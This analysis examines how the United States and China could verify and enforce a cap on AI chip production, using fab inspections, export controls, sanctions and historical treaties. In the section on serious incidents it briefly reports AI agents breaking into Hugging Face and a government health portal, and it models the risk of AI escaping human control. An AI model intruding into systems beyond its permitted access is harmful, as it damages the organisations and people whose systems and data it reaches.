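Inspectors can avoid the yield problem by accounting for dies instead of wafers. The 20,000 wafers in the example have 1.2 million dies, and every one should end up in a package, in storage or in the scrap. Chipmakers already test dies and record which ones fail. Inspectors would have to count the rejects too and watch their destruction, much as the MIRI draft proposes for finished chips. This is more intrusive than watching the exits, but inspectors would not have to estimate the yield.

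As a separate check, inspectors could count stacks of high-bandwidth memory. If each package takes eight stacks, 480,000 packages take 3.84 million. Memory makers test stacks before shipping them, so the main unknown is how many the packaging plant ruins. If inspectors were unsure of that share by one percentage point, they could lose track of about 38,000 stacks, enough for 4,800 packages or 12,000 H100-equivalents. That is less than a tenth of the uncertainty in the wafer count. Counting stacks wouldn't help with chips that use ordinary memory, as some of Huawei's probably do.

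### Trade secrets

Yield is one of a chipmaker's most valuable secrets, because competitors and customers could use it to work out what each chip costs to make. Inspectors who checked every die would learn the yield of every product. Inside the fab, they would also see which machines the company uses and the order in which wafers go through them. Design files would expose the work of Nvidia or Huawei, and delivery records would show how much each customer buys.

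Under American export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner can count as an export. Slides by SEMI (2026) list facility tours with visual inspection among the ways a company can do this. Chinese inspectors at TSMC's Arizona fabs might therefore need a licence, unless the agreement exempted them. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call the general problem the transparency-security trade-off, in which a state proves that it is complying by revealing things that it believes it would be safer keeping secret. They consider this the central political difficulty for some AI agreements.

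Governments could reduce the exposure of trade secrets by beginning with packaging and memory plants, then adding cameras at the fabs' exits, and allowing inspectors onto the fab floor mainly when the numbers didn't match. A packaging plant reveals much less about chipmaking than a fab does, and competitors can already buy the finished chips and take them apart. Cameras at a fab's exits can count boxes without showing the machines inside.

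### What anyone has tried

No government is known to have counted a fab's output under an international agreement, but companies and officials have tried several of the steps separately. Chip companies have had employees watch a production run and follow the sealed crates to their destination, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, which calls this expensive and hard to apply to millions of chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American export-control agency, requires certain approved data centres to keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

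BIS also visits some buyers of controlled goods. Avellar and Grunewald rate such inspections as highly effective but costly. They rate tracing chips through shipping documents as weak, because people can forge them. Inspections can fail too. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, and allege that the scheme included deceiving inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to test that machines work and to confirm the identity of the people showing them round.

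Arms control has a longer history of inspections. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years of the START nuclear treaty. But they were counting thousands of warheads, while chip inspectors would have millions of chips to check, so they would have to rely much more on samples and company records.

### Could a country build a secret fab?

An undeclared fab would not show up in any of these counts, but nobody is likely to build a leading-edge one in secret in the next few years. A fab is huge, draws tens of megawatts or more, and takes years to build, during which satellites can see it. Its owner would also need several EUV machines from ASML and a steady supply of parts.

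Experienced people are just as necessary. IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China* lists know-how as a separate requirement, alongside machines, design software and written knowledge. Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of experts could contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chipmaking, and think governments could keep track of them. That estimate is surely too low for chipmaking as a whole, since TSMC alone employs far more engineers, but it is more plausible for the people who could set up a new leading-edge process.

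Much of this protection depends on imports. If China learns to build and maintain its own machines, ASML's records will not cover the newest Chinese fabs, and inspectors will also have to watch Chinese toolmakers. The public may also learn of new machines late. Reuters reported the Shenzhen EUV prototype only months after engineers had finished it, though intelligence agencies may have known earlier. A factory running many such machines day and night would be much harder to hide than one laboratory prototype.

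SMIC probably has spare capacity, so for now inspectors in China would learn more by checking what its existing lines make than by searching for unknown fabs.

### New chips are easier to control than old ones

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks. Governments must prevent monitored chips from being used to break the rules, make sure new chips go to monitored sites, and find existing chips that nobody has declared. The paper examines how each task will change as better training methods reduce the computing power needed for a violation.

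Monitored chips can still be controlled, because inspectors watch each one and can have the power cut off as a last resort. New chips can also still be controlled, because they all pass through a handful of companies. Control of new chips would weaken if the threshold fell so low that a small, simple fab could make enough chips for a violation. But Koopmanschap and Barten argue that even this fab would be larger and easier to detect than the data centres governments would have to find at the same threshold.

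The search for undeclared chips is the first check to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that it stops working for data centres smaller than about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw roughly 10 megawatts. Satellites can usually recognise larger data centres by their cooling equipment, but smaller ones look increasingly like ordinary commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten could not completely rule out that an owner could deliberately hide a site of up to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

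The figure of 10,000 rests on a single test using public data, in which software searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed the four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, since they can combine images with informants, electricity records and intercepted messages. Public research is far from complete. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents to their owners, but its search for the buildings that hold them, which covered only large sites, has located only about 15% of the total.

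A lower limit on training compute is harder to enforce by looking for data centres. A data centre with the 320,000 or so H100s needed for a 10²⁷ FLOP run is very hard to hide. But 10,000 H100s could reach 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in ninety days, thirty times the MIRI draft's limit. Detection is therefore already too weak to enforce that limit on its own, so the draft would need most owners to declare their chips. A production cap avoids this problem because governments can check what fabs are making without finding chips that already exist.

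The analysis covers only what is technically possible. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that governments put the measures in place and do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. They acknowledge that legal and commercial obstacles may appear before technical ones.

### How soon could inspections start?

Estimates of when checks could be ready range from months to never, mainly because they describe different tasks. Scher and Thiergart rate most of the factory checks as highly feasible within a year. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) instead consider how to check what AI chips are computing. They propose six separate layers of verification: security features inside the chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.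 The three that rely on people could start soonest. A state could probably get round the other three until researchers have done much more work on them.

Harack and colleagues similarly judge that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports the widest range of views. Some experts think that verification hardware would take tens of millions of dollars and two years to reach production at scale, while others think it is impossible.

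| Measure | Readiness | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | under 1 year | Scher and Thiergart |
| Fab inspections with inventory audits | under 1 year | Scher and Thiergart |
| Intelligence on undeclared fabs | under 1 year | Scher and Thiergart |
| Tracking materials and machine parts | 1–3 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | little preparation needed | Baker and colleagues |
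| Monitoring devices in or on chips | after substantial research | Baker and colleagues |
| Rules on data-centre computing | within 5 years | Harack and colleagues |
| Verification hardware | 2 years to never | UN Scientific Advisory Board |

The short estimates for setting up factory checks are believable, because inspectors would need little more than access, cameras and records that companies already keep. But Scher and Thiergart assume political will comparable to the American response to the 11 September 2001 attacks, on a global scale. They also count only the time after governments have agreed to let inspectors in, and negotiating that access could easily take longer than organising the inspections.

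The cost of inspecting the factories should not be a serious obstacle. If a total of 40 fabs, memory plants and packaging plants each had 25 resident inspectors, at $300,000 a year per inspector including equipment, the bill would be $300 million a year. That is less than 0.2% of TSMC's revenue, and less than the $450 million that the Trump administration has requested for BIS in 2027. The staffing numbers are guesses. Following the chips to data centres around the world would cost more, because there are many more places to visit.

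## Whether the United States and China would agree

Inspectors could probably count new chips well enough to enforce a production cap, but both governments would first have to want one. As of the end of 2026, neither has proposed one. The United States would give up growth in an industry it leads, and China, depending on the terms, might give up its chance to catch up.

### How the terms would change the American lead

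If recent growth has continued, the five largest American owners will hold about 37 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, and Chinese owners about 2.7 million. The table shows both totals projected to the end of 2030 under three possible agreements. The projections assume that China relies on its own chips, that Chinese output grows 60% a year from 1.1 million in 2026 until it reaches a limit, and that no chips wear out.

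| Terms | American stock, 2030 | Chinese stock, 2030 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country adds chips | 37 million | 2.7 million | 14 to 1 |
| Each may add 5 million a year | 57 million | 17 million | 3.4 to 1 |
| Each may own up to 37 million | 37 million | 19 million | 1.9 to 1 |

The first two agreements limit new chips. The third limits the total each country may own, so it also covers chips that already exist.

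An equal freeze would preserve the American lead. Chinese companies would still have enough chips for about 17 simultaneous training runs the size of Grok 4's, but their chip supply would stay at 7% of the American level for as long as the agreement lasted.

If the United States and China could each own at most 37 million chips, American companies would have to stop expanding at once, while China could keep building and would catch up in 2032. A quota of 5 million new chips a year for each country would restrict only American companies for the first three years, because China could not reach it until 2030.

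Scher and colleagues concede in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that their plan gives up the American lead. They also estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A huge lead in chips has therefore produced a fairly small lead in models, and the United States might lose less by giving up some of its chip lead than the size of that lead suggests. American officials could reply that extra chips also let companies serve more users and run more experiments, and that the gap in models may widen as training runs grow.

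Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026. That would raise the total available to Chinese companies from 2.7 million H100-equivalents to about 3.6 million. Negotiators would have to decide whose quota covers a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents.

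### What a cap would cost

If governments held world output in 2027 at the 2026 level of 33 million H100-equivalents, it would be 49 million below the 82 million expected from the trend. At an assumed price of $15,000 each, that shortfall would be worth about $735 billion. The real loss would probably be smaller, because newer chips provide more computing per dollar and supply might not have grown that fast.

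A shortage would also raise prices. If the price rose 2.5-fold, buyers would spend as much on 33 million H100-equivalents as they would otherwise spend on 82 million. Chip designers would earn the same revenue while spending less on wafers, memory and packaging. Nvidia's profits could therefore rise under a cap, much as oil exporters' profits can when they agree to pump less. Cloud companies, AI developers and their customers would pay the higher prices.

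Share prices could fall even if chip revenue held up, because investors have paid for expected growth. To illustrate, if a cap cut the $14 trillion market value of TSMC's ten largest customers by a fifth, shareholders would lose $2.8 trillion. An American president would feel a fall of that size long before voters noticed any benefit from slower AI.

China would lose much less revenue than the United States, because Huawei's AI chip sales are much smaller than Nvidia's. Halting its long and expensive effort to stop depending on foreign chips would hurt Beijing more than the lost revenue. Both countries would also lose whatever useful work the unmade chips would have done.

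### When both would prefer a cap

A simple game shows when a cap would appeal to both sides. Each government can either keep to the cap or race. A government that keeps to it loses 1 unit through lower growth. If one government races while the other keeps to the cap, the one that races gains 4 from pulling ahead and the other loses 4. If either races, both also expect some loss from AI escaping human control, whoever built it.

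The table shows one government's payoff if it estimates that expected loss at 2 or at 8. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

| This government | The other | Payoff if expected loss is 2 | Payoff if expected loss is 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| caps | caps | −1 | −1 |
| races | caps | +2 | −4 |
| caps | races | −7 | −13 |
| races | races | −2 | −8 |

If the expected loss is 2, both governments would be better off under a cap (−1) than in a race (−2). But each would do better still by cheating (+2). This is a prisoner's dilemma, and without inspections the cap would collapse.

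When the expected loss is 8, a government no longer gains by cheating on a partner that keeps to the cap, because it gets −1 by complying and −4 by racing. If it believed the other was racing, it would still race, because it would get −8 instead of the −13 it would get by complying. Even two badly frightened governments would therefore need to see each other comply.

Let L be the expected loss from losing control, A the advantage from racing alone and c the cost of the cap. With no inspections, a government keeps to the cap, given that the other does, when

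L > A + c.

Now suppose inspectors catch cheating early with probability d, and the other government then races too. The cheat keeps its advantage only if nobody catches it, so the condition becomes

L > (1 − d) × A + c.

With the numbers above, the expected loss has to exceed 5 without inspections but only 1.4 if inspectors catch 90% of cheating. Good inspections can greatly lower this threshold, but not below the cost of the cap.

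Agreement also depends on the terms. A ratio that favours China would require the United States to give up more, while a freeze would require China to give up more. With perfect inspections, terms that suit both exist only if their combined expected losses exceed what they would give up in total. The government that worries more about losing control would probably have to accept the worse ratio.

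The game assumes that one country racing alone is as dangerous as two racing each other. A country with no competitor might be more careful, which would reduce its expected loss from 8 to, say, 4. Racing alone would then yield 0, compared with −1 for keeping to the cap, so a country would again be tempted to cheat.

Judging by their public statements, neither government is near the right-hand column. In June 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the biggest risk on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). McGuire thinks China remains close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Chinese leaders do warn about AI, but *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (The Korea Times, 2026) describes those warnings as mostly about powerful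 systems in foreign hands, which is a fear of falling behind.

### The naval treaty of 1922

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships, which were expensive, took years to finish and were too big to hide. The navy took nearly a third of Japanese government spending in 1921. When a conference opened in Washington that November, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the three countries stop building, scrap 66 ships and keep roughly the same relative strengths.

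The Washington Naval Treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy got 175,000 each. The five countries agreed to build almost no new battleships for ten years, and none above 35,000 tons.

Japan had wanted 70% of the American tonnage. American codebreakers learned from its telegrams that it would settle for 60%, so Hughes held out for that. In return, the Americans and British promised not to fortify most of their islands in the western Pacific, which made a smaller Japanese fleet safer near home. Japan also insisted on keeping the *Mutsu*, a new battleship on Hughes's scrap list. To balance it, the Americans finished two ships they had planned to scrap, and the British built two new ones.

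Like battleships, AI chips are expensive and can be counted, though inspectors would have to go inside factories to count them. But the starting ratio is much less favourable to a deal. Japan refused to go below 60% of the American level, while a freeze would leave China at 7%. To reach 60% of the present American stock, China would need about 19 million more H100-equivalents, which would take nearly 18 years to make at its 2026 rate. For China to reach a ratio like Japan's, its fabs would have to grow a lot under the cap, or American companies would have to sell it chips.

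The naval powers also had a financial reason to make a deal. Taxpayers paid for battleships, which earned nothing, and Congress was reluctant to fund the ships that would have put the American navy ahead of all others. Private investors pay for most AI chips and expect a profit, so a cap would not relieve either government's budget in the same way.

The treaty restricted the size of each cruiser but not their number, so the navies competed in cruisers instead. A 1930 treaty signed in London closed much of that gap. By then many Japanese officers saw their country's lower ratio as a humiliation, and a nationalist shot the prime minister who had accepted the London terms. Japan demanded equality, gave notice in December 1934 and left at the end of 1936. The next year it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the old limit.

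### Where talks stand in December 2026

Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, have met three times in 2026. In September they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", and to open a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. It isn't clear which incidents would qualify, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

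Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other about them. An AI agent breaking into computers in the other country is one incident that would likely meet the threshold. McGuire said these limited results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

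In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He warned that they "should harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The reported remarks include no commitment to slow development.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen the following week. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). He added that this had nothing to do with competition. According to VOA, no written statement from the meeting includes the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government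 has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

Trump and Xi plan to meet a fourth time in December, when the United States hosts the G20 summit in Miami. Ahead of that meeting, the senior Pentagon official Elbridge Colby said that Washington was "not pursuing the strangulation of China". The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) also describes regular talks between the two militaries on avoiding accidents at sea and in the air. But a memorandum on preventing accidents, which would require far less of the two countries than a chip cap, has moved slowly, partly because American officials disagree about it.

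China has shown no more interest in slowing down. In September the foreign ministry accused Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, of "fearmongering" after he called for a global slowdown. The state-run Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook". Much of the objection was to the export restrictions Amodei wanted to keep, so it does not prove that Beijing would refuse a cap with better terms.

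Chinese officials also have reason to doubt that any deal would survive a change of president. Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs* (2026), a Russian-language summary of an article in the American magazine of that name, reports an unspoken consensus in Beijing that Washington will turn more hostile after Trump leaves, if not before. China is therefore trying to secure gains it can keep if relations worsen. A cap would instead require China to stop expanding now in return for American restraint later.

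### American rules on chips for China

The United States is tightening its limits on China's access to chips while it talks to Beijing. It bans sales of the most advanced chips. Since January 2026 it has considered licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000, about 1.3 times that of an H100, and limits the speed of their memory.

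An exporter must show that sales to China won't delay American orders or take foundry capacity from chips for American users. It may ship to China at most half as much of a product as it ships to American customers. An independent American laboratory must also check the chips' performance, and may test samples to do so.

These conditions resemble parts of a chip agreement because they include a fixed ratio and outside testing, but only one side sets them. They also give American buyers priority for production capacity, whereas a cap would leave less of it for everyone.

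On 16 November the bureau announced restrictions on renting. They require a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million TPP, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). An H100 has 15,840, so the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 760 H100s.

That is enough for two training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP in ninety days, so the rule permits more than the MIRI draft would. The rule took effect on 19 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). It also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass chips on.

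The stated aim of the US rule on remote access to AI technology is to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The Treasury, whose secretary speaks for Washington on the AI dialogue, helped write the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Officials issued it on the day Trump left for Asia (Tang, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026).

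The chairmen of three House committees want Congress to go further and have asked for four bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to be included in the annual defence act, according to National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China’s remote access*. A formal treaty would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate. The Senate approved the 1922 naval treaty by 74 votes to 1, but a chip treaty that let China catch up would probably face much more opposition.

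In principle, Washington could offer to relax its export controls in exchange for a cap. Offering Nvidia's H200 chips would give it little leverage, since Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of them. Looser controls on high-bandwidth memory, which China requested in 2025, might be a more valuable offer, but the memory would also help Huawei make far more chips unless the cap already covered Huawei's output.

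### Who has called for a slowdown

Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, sets out three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, companies coordinating the pace of progress, and governments cooperating worldwide. He thinks global pacing needs China's cooperation, but he says a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous and wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. These export limits restrict who can get chips, but neither they nor the three steps would limit how many TSMC makes.

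In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, also warned in an essay that people could lose control of superintelligence, and urged researchers to depart from the "default path". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, shared the essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Neither mentions chip production in the passages VOA quotes.

Earlier appeals, which some laboratory employees signed, also leave out a cap on chip production. An open letter of March 2023 called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. It called for governments to track large pools of computing power but did not propose limiting the supply of chips. The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence and did not mention hardware.

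Proposals for a production cap have so far come from researchers who write draft treaties, not from people who run or work in AI laboratories. One likely reason is that a pause in training would immediately reduce the risk that people in the laboratories worry about, while a production cap would take years to do so. Laboratories also need more chips to serve their customers, so a cap would hurt their business even if they trained no new models.

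### Would a serious incident change this?

Trump told the leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He might change his mind if AI hurt many people, which it has not yet done. In 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. An AI system that shut down hospitals in the United States and China would be much harder to dismiss than these breaches. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, speaking about military AI, told VOA that deadly mistakes will recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider".

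The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is an encouraging precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union had negotiated over nuclear tests for years without agreeing on a treaty. Within ten months of the crisis, they had set up a hotline and signed a ban on all tests except those underground.

The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree to limit their numbers of missiles until 1972. The Soviet Union had only a few dozen long-range missiles during the Cuban missile crisis, but by 1972 it had built about 1,500 and caught up with the United States. China could behave the same way after an AI disaster, accepting better communication and some rules on AI use but refusing to limit its chips until it had more of them.

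An incident might also make each side more afraid of the other. Bessent has already argued that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use. If American officials blamed China for a disaster, they would probably want more chips and tighter export controls. If an American company caused it, Congress might regulate that company's models and leave fabs alone.

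Even governments that blamed AI itself would have reason to pause large training runs or cap compute first, because either measure would take effect much sooner than a production cap, which leaves existing chips running. Governments might add a production cap later to stop the number of chips they had to monitor from growing.

If there is no serious incident, the chance that the United States and China agree to cap chip production before Trump leaves office in January 2029 is perhaps 1–2%. If there is an incident and both countries blame it on AI rather than on each other, 10% seems reasonable, and a joint limit on AI training would be considerably more likely than a production cap.

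## Holding other countries to the limit by sanctions

If the United States and China agreed on a cap, most of the factories it limited would be in other countries. Taiwan makes most AI processors and South Korea makes most high-bandwidth memory, while the Netherlands and Japan supply machines and materials that leading-edge fabs need. A cap would fail unless these four governments enforced it on their own companies. Other countries could only buy chips or try to build their own chip industry, so the United States and China could put pressure on them with much less harm to themselves.

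### What the producing countries would lose

Capping 2027 output at the 2026 level of 33 million H100-equivalents would mean making 49 million fewer that year. Those are equivalent to about 20 million of Nvidia's B200s, which would take nearly 800,000 wafers and 160 million stacks of memory to make.

Assuming TSMC charges $20,000 a wafer, it would forgo about $16 billion, or 9% of its 2026 revenue. Assuming a memory stack sells for $400, memory makers would forgo about $64 billion in sales, most of it in South Korea. Their net loss would be smaller, because they could make ordinary memory instead, which is also scarce.

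AI chips and their memory used the equivalent of about 30 EUV machines in 2026, so the missing chips would have needed about 45 more. Those 45 machines are worth about €11 billion and are over half of what ASML plans to make in 2027. Other chipmakers would buy some of them. Japan's losses are harder to estimate because they would be spread across many suppliers of machines and chemicals and the start-up Rapidus.

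All of this is growth the companies hope for, and a shortage would raise the price of what they could still sell. The quota itself may therefore be the cheapest way to compensate them. If governments reserved the permitted output for existing makers, TSMC and SK Hynix could collect some of the extra revenue that would otherwise go to Nvidia.

Threats would work less well. South Korea sent nearly 40% of its exports to China and the United States in 2024, so it could hardly ignore a joint demand. But if the two countries refused to buy Korean memory chips, their own phone and server makers would soon run short of them. Taiwan would also worry about the United States bargaining with China over its most important industry, because it relies on the United States for its defence. It would probably want firmer security guarantees before it agreed.

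### How the tools work

The most basic tool is the export licence. A company that wants to sell a controlled product abroad applies to its government, which reviews the product, the buyer and the intended use, and can refuse. American rules also cover foreign chipmaking machines if more than 25% of their content is American, according to *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024).

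The foreign direct product rule extends American controls to certain foreign-made goods that incorporate US technology, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). Officials name the products, buyers or countries they want to restrict. A foreign maker whose goods fall under those restrictions needs an American licence if it used American technology, software or machines, even if the goods never enter the United States.

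Nearly every advanced fab uses American machines, so Washington can apply the rule to almost any advanced chip. It used the rule against Huawei in 2020, and TSMC stopped supplying the company that September.

Washington could also lower the 25% threshold to zero. Patel and colleagues say every machine Tokyo Electron ships contains some American intellectual property, software or parts, so a zero threshold would let Washington block Japanese and Dutch sales on its own. Foreign toolmakers would then try to remove American content from their machines, but Patel and colleagues think that is effectively impossible even in the medium term.

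Withdrawing service affects machines a fab already has. Estimates of how fast this works vary, and all concern China. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) says that yields at Chinese fabs would degrade within 12–18 months without ASML's maintenance. Patel and colleagues expected a zero threshold, which would cover service as well as sales, to leave existing Chinese fabs "severely handicapped if not inoperable within six months". A third party with EUV machines would be at least as exposed, because those machines need more maintenance.

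Financial sanctions work through banks. When the US Treasury puts a company on its sanctions list, American banks must freeze its assets and refuse its payments. Foreign banks that keep dealing with it risk losing access to dollars. These sanctions are useful against brokers and shell companies, which need to move money across borders. They would do less to stop a government from funding a fab at home, though it would still have to pay foreign suppliers.

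Access to computing can serve as a reward. Belfield argues that countries with strict rules would refuse to supply a "compute haven", a country that attracted AI developers by not regulating them, because the haven would undercut their security and their companies. He expects large importers without effective regulation, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, to resent this.

### MIRI's terms for countries outside

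MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, combines most of these tools. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to any country that hadn't joined. They would also need authorisation to sell such a country any other chip made on a 28 nm or more advanced process. If the coalition refused to authorise any of these sales, the country's carmakers and phone assemblers would struggle to get parts.

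A non-member could still rent chips in member countries, under the same monitoring as everyone else, though the draft's notes suggest that members could end this access too.

A later post by the MIRI Technical Governance Team also proposes banning imports of AI services from non-members and limiting their supplies of raw materials. Members would forbid their citizens to fund, teach or otherwise help banned AI research anywhere. Countries that joined could use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes, and poorer ones would also get technical help and have part of their monitoring costs paid.

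If a country pursued superintelligence anyway, members would normally start with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The draft then permits sabotage, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. These "protective actions" are meant to stop work aimed at superintelligence, so it isn't clear that members could use them against a country that only built a fab.

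The MIRI team claims that the agreement can work without worldwide membership. It argues that if the United States, China and their close allies all joined, nobody outside the agreement could make state-of-the-art AI chips. Existing chips in non-member countries would gradually fail or become obsolete, and members would monitor what outsiders did on rented chips.

This is convincing for new chips, but much less so for chips a country already has. A non-member that already had 50,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in ninety days, some 150 times the draft's training limit, and could keep doing so for years. The team accepts that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips must join, and that a pause without global coverage can't remove the danger completely. So in practice, "partial" membership means that only countries with few chips and no important suppliers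 can stay out.

### Smuggled chips and borrowed names

American controls on China are the best test so far of whether governments can keep chips from a country that wants them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. That would be roughly a third of China's total computing power and 3% of the world's.

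Epoch AI reached the figure by combining two estimates. For the first, it added up the chips that indictments and press investigations described as leaving legal supply chains, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then discounted this total for false or exaggerated claims and scaled up the result to account for undiscovered smuggling. Its central guess was that a quarter of smuggling is discovered, but it allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. For the second estimate, it multiplied the likely number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each one handled. The median was about 530,000 for the first estimate and 700,000 for the second.

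Two alleged schemes make up nearly nine-tenths of the 282,000. One involves servers from Supermicro, an American company, and the other chips apparently missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. But if the pattern is right, most known smuggling went through a few big buyers, whom inspectors could check much more easily than hundreds of small traders.

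Epoch AI's median estimate is that 480,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled in 2025 alone, nearly 4% of that year's world output. Smuggling on that scale would have defeated an attempt to keep non-members below a training limit, since that many chips could do about 1,500 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP at once. It would not have broken a production cap, because smuggling moves chips between owners without adding to the number made.

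If China joined a cap, chip smugglers would lose their largest known market. China doesn't currently outlaw the sale of export-controlled chips, but as a member it would have reason to. But a cap would also make chips scarcer and more expensive, so smuggling them to countries that hadn't joined would be more profitable. Smuggled chips already sometimes sell for 1.5 to 2 times the original price.

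Huawei got around the rules at an earlier stage. Patel and colleagues report that it obtained thousands of advanced wafers from TSMC through Bitmain and Sophgo, two Chinese firms that could still place orders there. TSMC's checks on the final customer were too weak to catch this. Unlike smuggling, this kind of deception could break a production cap if a fab recorded AI processors as another product. Inspectors could detect this by examining the dies.

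Machines are a more serious leak, because a fab can use them for decades. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei's network of chip companies would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the fourth-largest buyer. Much of this was possible because Washington restricted only particular companies and fabs. An automated overhead track connected one restricted SMIC building to an unrestricted one that could import advanced machines. American toolmakers also used factories in Malaysia and Singapore to ship equipment they couldn't have sent from the United States. The memory maker CXMT renamed a process "19 nm", just above the 18 nm limit, though a change in how officials measured the process had already put it outside the controls.

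Patel and colleagues concluded that officials should treat all fabs in a country as interchangeable. The same rule would suit a cap, and it would be easier to apply to most third countries than to China, which had a large legal chip industry where it could hide restricted machines.

### How far allies have gone along

Allies have usually followed American controls, but late and only in part. The United States restricted exports of chipmaking machines in October 2022. Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment took effect in July 2023 and the Netherlands' controls in September, according to Asia Financial's *Dutch Restrict Chip Exports Amid US Push to Tighten China Curbs*.

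The three governments still disagree about servicing. American companies may not maintain machines at advanced Chinese fabs, but ASML and Tokyo Electron may, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains. The MATCH Act, introduced in Congress in April 2026, would give allies 150 days to adopt equivalent rules. If they didn't, the United States would extend its own rules to their companies. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that the bill would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to anyone in China and cover every affiliate of five Chinese chip companies, which would close some of the loopholes Huawei used.

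The Dutch government has called the bill's reach "unacceptable between partners", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. It wants to decide on exports itself, case by case. ASML's finance chief has said that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14–15%, or nearly €5 billion based on its 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion.

Delay has given China time to prepare. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that Chinese chipmakers bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and that the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough for three years of expansion. A country that expected a chip cap could stockpile machines too while others negotiated, so limits on machine sales would need to start before the talks finished.

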